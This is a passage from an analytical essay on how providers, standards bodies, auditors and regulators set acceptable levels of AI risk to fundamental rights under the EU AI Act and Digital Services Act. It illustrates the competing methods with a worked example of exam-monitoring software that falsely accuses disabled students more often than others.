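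The model's grading is also less certain than its agreement with human graders makes it look. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a grader that rated everything "mild" would also be within one level on every case that wasn't severe. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the model can tell moderate cases from severe ones, and a provider would most likely put a limit between those two levels.

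The study could best support a limit that compares each new model with an earlier one, like the railway rule GAMAB. Grading errors would matter less if the same grader assessed both models and made similar mistakes on each. With two samples of 1.5 million conversations, a rise of about 8% in the rate of severe cases of distorted beliefs would be statistically significant. The provider would also have to check that its users hadn't changed. In feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was a change in the models, the users, or which users chose to give feedback.

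Such a limit would need a fixed baseline. If a provider compared each model only with the one before, every release could be 8% worse without clearly failing the test, and after ten releases the rate would have more than doubled.

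## Who decides what is acceptable, and how well do they do it?

Article 9 of the AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models both leave companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Evidence about how they decide is recent and patchy, but it suggests that most organisations overlook some of the rights their systems affect and rarely explain how much risk would be too much.

### What providers notice and miss

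The most direct evidence comes from *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Its researchers held 38 interviews in 2024 and early 2025 about AI systems used in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Twenty-six interviewees worked for providers or deployers, and 12 were experts such as academics and campaigners.

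None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. When they considered other rights, they usually thought of discrimination. In four of the five fields, none of them explicitly mentioned the right most obviously at stake.

| Field | One of the systems discussed | Right that no provider or deployer mentioned |
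|---|---|---|
| Education | Assesses young children's reading | Right to education |
| Employment | Ranks or shortlists job applicants | Right to engage in work |
| Law enforcement | Estimates whether a reported theft is false | Presumption of innocence |
| Public benefits | Classifies applicants' health for social insurance | Right to social security |

In the fifth field, asylum, the provider of a dialect identification system saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later acknowledged that the system's output might influence decisions. An expert explained that if the system gets an applicant's dialect wrong, officials will assume the applicant is lying about where they come from.

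The sample is too small to represent the industry, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems didn't yet apply. Interviewees may also have considered rights they didn't mention. But a provider can't set a criterion for a risk it hasn't identified.

Many of the assessments were informal. One asylum authority relied on the "unspoken" premise that its search tool didn't compromise applicants' rights. An organisation that used AI in recruitment had tested for bias by gender and age. The tests raised awareness but led to no new measures or policies.

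Formal audits can also miss bias. One deployer of a system for rating how dangerous prisoners are told FRA that two audits had found no bias related to the variables the system uses. An expert said that the system appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk ratings. The deployer and the expert could both be right if ethnicity isn't one of those variables and the auditors didn't test for ethnic bias separately.

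A recruitment provider asked the question that Article 9 leaves open: "What is acceptable and how to measure it?" FRA proposes a four-step assessment whose last step is to judge whether the interference is necessary and whether the risk of a violation is proportionate to the system's benefits. This test is sensible, but the provider still has to make both judgments. A deployer in the same field found that ten bias metrics could "tell 10 different stories", which leaves plenty of room for what Gasiola and colleagues call risk hacking.

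Before this, providers also decide whether their system counts as high-risk. People discussing the same system sometimes disagreed about this. One interviewee thought a system wasn't high-risk because its safeguards ruled out any risk, but a risk assessment is supposed to establish whether they do.

### How platforms rate risks to rights

Online platforms have been publishing their assessments for longer. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic" risks every year, including risks to fundamental rights. They must consider how severe and how probable the risks are, reduce them, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. Much of what they assess is AI, such as the algorithms that recommend and remove posts.

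*Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the civil society organisation ECNL, reviews the reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. ECNL found that the companies generally listed their criteria for severity but didn't explain what level of risk they would accept. No report covered all the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. YouTube, for example, considered whether outsiders could obtain users' data, but not how its own advertising system profiles users.

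TikTok gave the risk remaining to fundamental rights in 2025 a single rating, "medium". It named five rights as the most relevant, but a reader can't tell whether privacy or freedom of expression is in more danger. *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) notes that TikTok had said in its first report, two years earlier, that it couldn't analyse each right in detail.

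A "medium" risk on one platform can't be compared with a "medium" risk on another because platforms used different scales. Watolla (2026) shows in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* that Snapchat graded severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X on five, while Google published no scale.

| Risk | Facebook: before safeguards | Facebook: after | Instagram: before safeguards | Instagram: after |
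|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Copyright and similar infringements | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All three risks on Facebook end up in tier 2. This may be because Meta's safeguards work best against the gravest risks, or because its assessors regard tier 2 as the right place to finish, but the ratings alone don't show which. The estimates of risk before safeguards are also partly guesswork, because these platforms have had safeguards for years. Google acknowledged in its report that such estimates are "necessarily theoretical, imprecise, and abstract".

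Companies sometimes know much more than they publish. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compared Meta's and TikTok's assessments with internal documents released in US lawsuits about harm to children. The companies' assessments listed safety tools such as parental controls and break reminders, but often fewer than 2% of children on a platform used them. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional break feature.

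TikTok's managers initially required that new tools for managing screen time reduce use of the app by no more than 5%. This limit was an acceptability criterion for the company's losses, and it restricted how far TikTok could reduce the risk to children. The documents give an incomplete picture because the lawsuits are continuing and much of the material comes from the plaintiffs' filings.

### Who should decide?

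The case for letting providers decide is that they know their systems best and can change them before anyone is harmed. Meta's accurate forecast supports the claim that providers know their systems, but TikTok's 5% limit shows that knowledge isn't enough, because a provider usually bears the cost of reducing a risk while other people suffer the harm.

The relevant knowledge is also split between providers and their customers. FRA points out that providers can't foresee every way customers will use a system, and that customers may not know how the provider built it. Many people in both groups know little about fundamental rights.

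Standards bodies could make decisions more consistent. If each provider of recruitment AI sets its own limit on acceptable risk, one may reject a system that another would sell, which gives the less careful company an advantage. Several people FRA interviewed welcomed the AI Act because they expected it to make competition fairer. But the draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, lets each provider set the acceptable level of risk. It would make companies' procedures more alike, though their limits could still differ.

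If standards bodies did set the limits, critics would question their right to do so. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that these bodies are private associations. Anyone can apply to join a national standards body, but membership costs money. Industry is the largest group in ISO, which supplies almost a third of the publications of CEN, a European standards body.

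A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers, and the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* (2016) that such standards form part of EU law. A committee that set an acceptable rate of wrongful rejections for women would therefore come close to legislating.

Carsten Orwat and colleagues make a broader objection in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, which concerns the Commission's original proposal for the Act. Someone has to choose a conception of fairness, decide how to add up different risks, and set the acceptable level. These choices are political and moral, and Orwat and colleagues warn that the choices will lack democratic legitimacy if companies and standards committees make them without wider public debate.

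Better representation on committees would help with this problem, but not with another that Gornet and Maxwell raise. They argue that no standard can certify compliance with fundamental rights, because whether something violates them depends too much on context and is for a court to decide. Suppose a system ranks job applicants partly by how much they can lift, which puts women at a disadvantage. A warehouse might be able to justify this, but an office couldn't. The software is the same in both cases, so testing the software alone can't show whether it violates anyone's rights.

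Product standards already deal with some differences in context by specifying what a product is for. For example, the provider could sell the ranking system only to warehouses. But some warehouses may have lifting equipment that makes strength unnecessary, so a standard can't settle every case in advance. It can require the provider to measure the effect on women and give the result to customers, who can then check whether they have a justification for it. Gornet and Maxwell accept that standards can encourage good practice in this way.

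Courts can't make the whole decision, because they usually rule after the harm has happened, and only if someone brings a case, whereas a provider has to decide before it sells anything. Parliaments can ban particular practices, as the AI Act does, but they can't set a limit for every product. FRA therefore has providers assess the risk of a violation and leaves courts to decide whether one has occurred.

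This is a reasonable division of labour, as long as someone else checks the provider's judgement. The critics argue convincingly that a company or private committee shouldn't have the final say, but less convincingly that it shouldn't make even a provisional decision. Under the Act, however, providers of most of the listed high-risk systems, including recruitment systems, can check their own compliance. FRA concludes that self-assessment works properly only alongside independent oversight.

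### Asking the people affected

Consultation can uncover risks that providers miss. FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public, six of whom discussed the system for detecting false reports to the police. Their main worry was that people wouldn't know about it, and one asked how anyone could complain about a system they had never heard of. By contrast, the one law enforcement provider in the study and one of the two deployers weren't aware of any particular risks to rights.

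There is much less evidence that consultation changes decisions. The DSA's preamble says platforms should involve affected groups in their assessments. ECNL found that Facebook named the subjects it had discussed, such as women's safety, but did not report what people said or how it responded. TikTok mentioned attending a human rights conference but not what it learned there. X consulted mostly governments and law enforcement agencies.

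Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients could only advise, and the city piloted its welfare model despite the council's objections. Users' representatives in the US military can veto high and serious risks, but job applicants have no comparable power.

### Auditors and regulators

Independent sign-off has had mixed results under the DSA. Bernard reports that in the first round of audits, the accountancy firm EY found that Google had complied "in all material respects", even though Google had not documented its scoring well enough for auditors to repeat the ratings. EY asked Google to improve the documentation.

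The consultancy FTI was harsher about X, finding that it judged its safeguards only by counting valid user reports and false positives, and that it hadn't supplied some of the evidence FTI requested. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that platforms have to correct the deficiencies auditors identify. X replied that it would wait for the result of a European Commission investigation before acting on the recommendations.

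The auditors of Meta and TikTok declined to reach a conclusion on most of the relevant duties, because the Commission was already investigating both companies. This left the public without an independent opinion on the companies under the most suspicion. Google promised to explain its scores better, but none of the responses Bernard describes changed a rating.

Regulators have more power, since the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA, and suggested that TikTok change the app's design. The harm at issue is close to loss of autonomy. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them.

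The European Commission has also begun to review the ratings themselves. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, announces a preliminary finding that Meta didn't properly assess the severity and probability of scam advertisements. This case is about fraud, but a regulator could examine a rating of discrimination risk in the same way. But the process is slow. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and says the risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments.

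The clearest results of the EU's Digital Services Act so far concern transparency. Eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that TikTok made binding commitments to show complete advertisements in its public archive and update it within 24 hours. The Commission also fined X €120 million for misleading "verified" badges and for failings in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. Neither case shows that a regulator has made a platform accept less risk to people's rights.

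Under Article 77 of the AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand a provider's documentation when their work requires it, and can sometimes ask for a system to be tested. These powers could expose a poor judgement about acceptable risk, but FRA warns that the bodies may not have the money or technical staff to use them.

### Publishing the criteria

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, where Chapman and Steinberg work, called the first published DSA assessments an important step towards transparency. They also made the companies easier to criticise, particularly X, whose first report set out scores for the initial risk, the safeguards and the remaining risk side by side. This let Bernard see that it was often unclear how the safeguards had reduced the risk. The same weakness would have been much harder to spot in the other companies' reports.

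Publishing the assessments has done less to improve them. By the third round, four of the five platforms that ECNL studied had a separate section on fundamental rights, and the reports were easier to read, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which examines risks to elections and public debate, similarly describes the second round as consolidation rather than learning.

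The reports are also hard to use. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call them legalistic and lengthy, and describe a library they helped create that lets AI assistants search the reports. Search tools can find a rating, but not the reasons for it if the company didn't write them down.

Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Click, Branch, Audit*, try to make companies record those reasons. For each affected right, their decision tree takes an assessor through the interference, its possible justification and its severity, so that an auditor can see where they disagree with the assessor. They developed the tree in workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts. The workshops tested its design, so it is still unknown whether a platform that used it would accept less risk.

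### Complaints and appeals

Appeals provide the best evidence that a remedy changes decisions. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 (51%) of the 483,750 moderation decisions that users complained about. TikTok restored about 1.3 million posts after just over 3 million complaints (43%).

ECNL contrasts TikTok's figure with the company's claim that its automated moderation is more than 98% accurate. Both figures could be right, because people mostly appeal when they think a decision is wrong. If a platform removed 100 million posts and 98% of the removals were correct, 2 million would still be wrong, enough to account for 1.3 million successful appeals.

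X made a less defensible calculation. Users appealed about 2% of the labels that restrict a post's reach, and X overturned 1% of the labels they appealed. X concluded that its labels were about 99% accurate, but that figure covers only the appealed labels. Users who didn't appeal may not have noticed the label or may not have thought an appeal was worthwhile.

A successful appeal corrects only the decision being appealed, so a platform can reverse many decisions without reconsidering how much error it accepts. ECNL found that neither YouTube nor TikTok seriously considered in its risk assessment why it had reversed so many.

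For many AI systems, people don't know there is anything to appeal against. Two asylum authorities told FRA that they don't tell applicants when they use AI to search for country-of-origin information. Applicants can argue on appeal that officials overlooked a relevant source, but not that the AI was at fault. The deployer of an AI system used in schools sent parents a letter calling the system's analysis of their children's reading "completely objective", and had no formal process for complaints about the results.

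Appeals also work better for removed posts than for rejected job applications. YouTube can put a video back online, but by the time an applicant wins an appeal, the employer has probably hired someone else.

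## What would workable criteria for risks to rights look like?

Anyone who sets a limit on a risk to rights needs a method for choosing it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act into questions for providers, including how they define "acceptable residual risk" and why they accept each risk that remains. Legal scholars have proposed several procedures for answering these questions, and a hypothetical example shows how much the results can differ.

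A university uses webcam software to monitor students who take exams at home. The software flags behaviour such as looking away from the screen, and the exams office accuses the flagged students of cheating. In one year, 500 of these accusations are false.

| | Sittings | False accusations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled students | 16,667 | 167 | 1.0% |
| Other students | 83,333 | 333 | 0.4% |
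| All students | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |

If disabled students were falsely accused at the same rate as other students, there would be about 100 fewer false accusations. Assume that an accused student waits six weeks for a hearing and gets no exam result until then. The AI Act lists exam monitoring as a high-risk use, so the provider has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some of the possible safeguards are up to the university, so assume that the provider and the university decide together.

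### ALARP and the state of the art

Teichmann maps the AI Act's categories onto the three regions that HSE uses for workplace risks. Banned systems are in the unacceptable region, high-risk systems are tolerable if their risk is ALARP, and minimal-risk systems are broadly acceptable. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the system's category, its foreseeable misuse, and the state of the art, meaning the best methods reasonably available. A risk becomes acceptable when any further measure to reduce it would cost grossly more than the measure is worth. A bias that is acceptable today may become unacceptable as methods improve.

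The Act's categories are a poor substitute for HSE's limits because they depend mainly on what a system is for, while HSE's regions are set by a person's yearly risk of death. Exam software that falsely accuses 1 student in 10 is in the same category as software that falsely accuses 1 in 100,000.

Teichmann holds that nobody should deploy a high-risk system if even state-of-the-art measures can't make its risk acceptable, and that systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable. But in an example about electricity grids, Teichmann suggests that a provider could defend a risk as ALARP if nobody yet knows how to remove it. Deciding which position applies to a bias that nobody can fix requires an upper limit on acceptable risk, and the article has none for non-physical harm. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) takes the stricter view that a system's departures from what people intended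 aren't acceptable simply because they are inevitable.

To apply ALARP to the exam software, assume that preventing a false accusation is worth €500 and that a cost is grossly disproportionate if it is more than four times the benefit. The university considers three measures, each added to the ones before it.

| Measure | Cost per year | False accusations prevented | Value of benefit | Cost ÷ benefit | Required? |
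|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews each flagged recording before any accusation | €40,000 | 300 | €150,000 | 0.3 | Yes |
| A second person reviews doubtful cases | €60,000 | 50 | €25,000 | 2.4 | Yes |
| A person watches every sitting live | €2 million | 100 | €50,000 | 40 | No |

The software is acceptable after the first two measures, with 150 false accusations a year. The calculation ignores who is accused, so it accepts the software even though disabled students would still be 2.5 times as likely to be falsely accused if the reviews help both groups equally. The result also depends heavily on the €500 figure. At €100, the second measure would cost 12 times its benefit, and the university could accept 200 false accusations.

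### Risk scenarios and a weight formula

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, wrote before the Act was final and objected to assigning risk by broad areas of use such as education. They build a scenario for each application from four inputs, which they take from research on climate change:

- Hazard: the software treats eye movements as evidence of cheating.
- Exposure: students' results, privacy and equal treatment are at stake.
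- Vulnerability: some students have disabilities that affect their eye movements.
- Response: the university has some safeguards already, such as hearings.

The method is useful because it makes assessors look at how these factors interact. Gaze tracking or an eye condition alone may cause no trouble in an exam, but together they produce false accusations. Novelli and colleagues also count the risks of whatever would replace a system, so anyone proposing to ban the software would have to consider the mistakes human invigilators make.

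The assessor then estimates severity and likelihood and looks up the risk category in a five-by-five matrix. Suppose a false accusation counts as "serious", the second-highest severity level. The lowest likelihood band runs from 0 to 20%, so the result depends on which event the assessor chooses to assess.

| Event | Probability | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A student is falsely accused in one sitting | 0.5% | Minimal |
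| A student without a disability is falsely accused during a degree with 24 exams | 9% | Minimal |
| A disabled student is falsely accused during a degree with 24 exams | 21% | High |
| Somebody is falsely accused this year | Practically 100% | Unacceptable |

The figures for a whole degree assume that each exam carries an independent chance of a false accusation. If the software misreads the same students every time, it will accuse fewer students but accuse each of them more often. By contrast, the infusion pump's matrix would have classed a serious harm with a probability of 0.5% as unacceptable. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that other people might assign some cells to different categories. For rare harms, though, the width of the lowest probability band matters more than how the cells are categorised.

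The last step checks whether the category is proportionate, using a simplified version of Alexy's weight formula:

Result = (I × W₁) ÷ (C × W₂)

I is how much the rules for that category would interfere with the system's purpose, scored as 1 for minimal risk, 2 for limited, 4 for high and 16 for a ban. C is how important it is to protect the competing right in this case, scored as 1 (light), 2 (moderate), 4 (severe) or 16 (major). W₁ is the general importance of the purpose, and W₂ is the general importance of the right. A result below 1 means the rules are too lenient, and one above 4 means they are too strict. This range quantifies "grossly disproportionate", and is the source of the factor of four in the ALARP calculation above.

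For the exam software, assume that honest exams and students' rights are equally important in general, and that protecting the students scores 4. Treating the software as high-risk gives 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and banning it gives 16 ÷ 4 = 4. Both results are within the range, so the formula can't be used to choose between regulating the software and banning it. If protecting the students scores only 2, a ban gives 16 ÷ 2 = 8, which is too strict.

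The paper's example, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is equally sensitive. It scores exactly 4, the top of the range from 1 to 4, and halving one of the scores for the competing principle would take it out of that range. Novelli and colleagues state their assumption that the values can be put on a common scale. They say much less to defend the range, although it determines what counts as proportionate.

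### Ranking the rights

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) continues this work but leaves probability out of its formula. An assessor describes the different ways of using a system, lists the rights that each affects, marks each right as promoted or demoted, and ranks the rights. A promoted right adds points and a demoted one subtracts them. The number of points is the number of rights divided by the right's rank, so with three rights, the first is worth 3 points, the second 1.5 and the third 1. The option with the most points counts as the least risky.

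Suppose the university can either monitor exams with cameras or remove the cameras. Monitoring makes grading fairer but reduces equal treatment and privacy, and removing the cameras does the reverse.

| Ranking of rights | Monitoring | No cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment, privacy, fair grading | 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 | 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 |
| Fair grading, equal treatment, privacy | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 |

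The result depends on how the values are ranked. In one of the paper's examples, a university can award scholarships by income, which promotes social assistance, or by academic record, which promotes merit. Both options demote privacy, so the choice depends on whether social assistance or merit ranks higher.

The exam software would get the same scores with 5 false accusations as with 500, because the formula counts only whether each right is demoted. The formula also identifies the least risky option without establishing whether it is acceptable. If monitoring were the only option the university considered, it would rank first with −3.5 points.

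Ferrigno and colleagues accept that rights are hard to rank in the abstract, and want assessors to justify a ranking for each situation with a proportionality analysis. This is sensible, but it means that assessors make the difficult decision during that analysis and use the formula only to record it.

### No worse than human invigilators

The university could instead compare the software with the invigilators it replaces, as the railway rule GAMAB would. Assume that invigilators in an exam hall would falsely accuse 0.6% of students, whether disabled or not.

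| | Invigilators | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled students | 100 | 167 |
| Other students | 500 | 333 |
| Total | 600 | 500 |

As with Amsterdam's welfare model, the result depends on the comparison. The software passes if only the total matters, but fails if no group may be worse off. Neither comparison includes the filming of people's bedrooms, which exams in a hall don't require.

### A sequence of tests

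A university could also ask several questions in a fixed order, so that a good answer to one can't make up for a bad answer to another. The version below combines the courts' proportionality test with a severity-first approach. Each step needs an assumption about the case.

1. Legal bars: does the law forbid any part of the system? The AI Act bans most systems that infer students' emotions, so software that looked for nervous faces would fail here, however accurate it was. Assume that this software tracks only gaze, sound and activity on the screen.
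2. Severity: how bad are the interferences? Every student is certain to be filmed, and some are falsely accused. Assume that waiting six weeks for a result can cost a student a job offer, so the accusations are serious and the other tests apply strictly.
3. Necessity and alternatives: could the university keep exams honest in a less harmful way? Assume that many students live too far away to use an exam hall. The university must still have a person review each flagged recording, since this protects students without making it easier to cheat.
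4. Distribution: does one group suffer more of the harm, and is there a good reason? Assume that gaze tracking causes the gap and catches few cheats whom the other checks would miss. There is then no good reason for the gap, and the provider must remove gaze tracking.
5. Remedy: can an accused student see the evidence and get a decision before the damage is done? Six weeks is too long.

The software fails as it stands, but it could pass with human review, much faster hearings and no gaze tracking. This procedure is the only one that requires the provider to address the cause of the gap, and it does so without putting a price on a false accusation.

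Applying the five questions still involves value judgements. Someone has to decide how much extra cheating would justify keeping gaze tracking. If 50 students a year are still falsely accused after all the changes, someone also has to decide whether 50 is acceptable, and the questions don't provide a number.

### If the facts were different

The table shows how three changes to the case would affect four of the verdicts.

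| Rule | The university reverses false accusations within a day | A less intrusive exam format exists | Nobody knows the rate for disabled students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix, per sitting | Still minimal | No change | No change |
| No worse than invigilators | No change | No change | Passes on the total, but nobody can compare the groups |
| ALARP | Requires fewer safeguards | Requires the new format unless its cost is grossly disproportionate | Depends on the total alone |
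| Sequence of tests | Passes on remedy but still fails on distribution | Fails on necessity | Fails on distribution until someone tests it |

Suppose that fast reversal makes a false accusation much less harmful, so preventing one is worth €50 instead of €500. ALARP would still require the first reviewer, who would cost 2.7 times the benefit, but not the second, who would cost 24 times the benefit. The university could therefore accept 200 false accusations instead of 150. This is reasonable if reversing an accusation undoes the harm. But a disabled student may have to reveal a medical condition to clear her name, and reversing the accusation would not undo that disclosure.

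Coursework followed by a short interview might be a less intrusive format. Suppose it tests students equally well, prevents all 500 false accusations and costs an extra €1.5 million a year. That is six times the €250,000 benefit, so the university could refuse it under ALARP. In the sequence of tests, the software would fail the necessity test even if it never made a mistake, because the university could test students equally well without filming them at home. The university might reply that an option costing €1.5 million isn't a real alternative, so cost can also affect the necessity test.

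If the university knows only the total, disabled students could account for none of the 500 false accusations or all of them, so their rate could be anywhere from 0 to 3%. Testing would narrow this range slowly. By the surgeons' 3/n rule, 300 sittings by disabled students without a false accusation would still be compatible with a true rate of 1%, and lowering the upper limit to 0.4% would take 750 such sittings.

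A missing figure should count as a failure here. Otherwise, there would be an incentive not to collect data, a problem Gasiola and colleagues describe. Testing with volunteers would avoid the need to record every student's disability.

### Slow, unpredictable and hard to audit

The strongest objection to the sequence of tests is that it may be impossible to enforce. An auditor can check a limit on false accusations by counting them, but the five tests require lawyers, disability specialists and students, and two honest assessors could disagree at every step. If they agreed on each test 80% of the time, independently of the other tests, they would agree on all five about a third of the time. A provider couldn't predict the verdict before building the software, and a six-month assessment might describe a version no longer in use.

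Enforcement may also concentrate on whatever is easy to check. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the AI Act's obligations that "bite hardest" are the auditable ones, such as risk management plans and technical documentation. A provider could write persuasive answers to all five questions without changing anything it does.

Novelli and colleagues concede that their scenarios might give companies too little guidance, discourage investment at first and lead to different decisions in different countries. They suggest that the European Commission could specify the main risk factors for each use, that software could do some of the work, and that a few companies could try the method first. They predict that better-fitting rules will eventually save companies money, but have no cost data to support this. Mantelero (2025) also calls for a "lean" assessment, which would still combine expert judgement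 with participation by affected people.

Formal logic could make the reasoning in an assessment easier to follow. *Normative Risk Assessment in the AI Act* (Ferrigno, Billi and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that orders rights and detects conflicts between them, so it can explain the trade-offs. An auditor could then check whether a verdict follows from the ranking of rights, but the framework wouldn't show whether the ranking itself is justified.

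The objection is convincing against asking five open-ended questions about every product. It is a weaker defence of the matrix, because an auditor could confirm the arithmetic behind "minimal", "high" and "unacceptable" for the same exam software. A better solution is to have the difficult argument once for each type of system and turn the result into conditions that an auditor can check. Ferrigno and colleagues describe a similar practice in constitutional law, called definitional balancing, in which whoever decides a case also states a rule for later ones. For exam monitoring, the conditions might be:

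- The software doesn't infer emotions or track gaze.
- A person reviews each flagged recording before the university accuses anyone.
- In every group tested, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for false accusations is below 0.2% of sittings.
- An accused student can see the recording and gets a decision within three working days.
- The university suspends the software if new data show that it no longer meets these conditions.

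The 0.2% figure is still a value judgement, and an education regulator that consults students would be better placed to make it than each software company. The condition would also be demanding, because a provider would need more than 1,500 test sittings from each group to meet it, even with no false accusations. Few universities have enough students with any one rare disability, so providers would have to pool data from many universities or exclude these students from automated monitoring.
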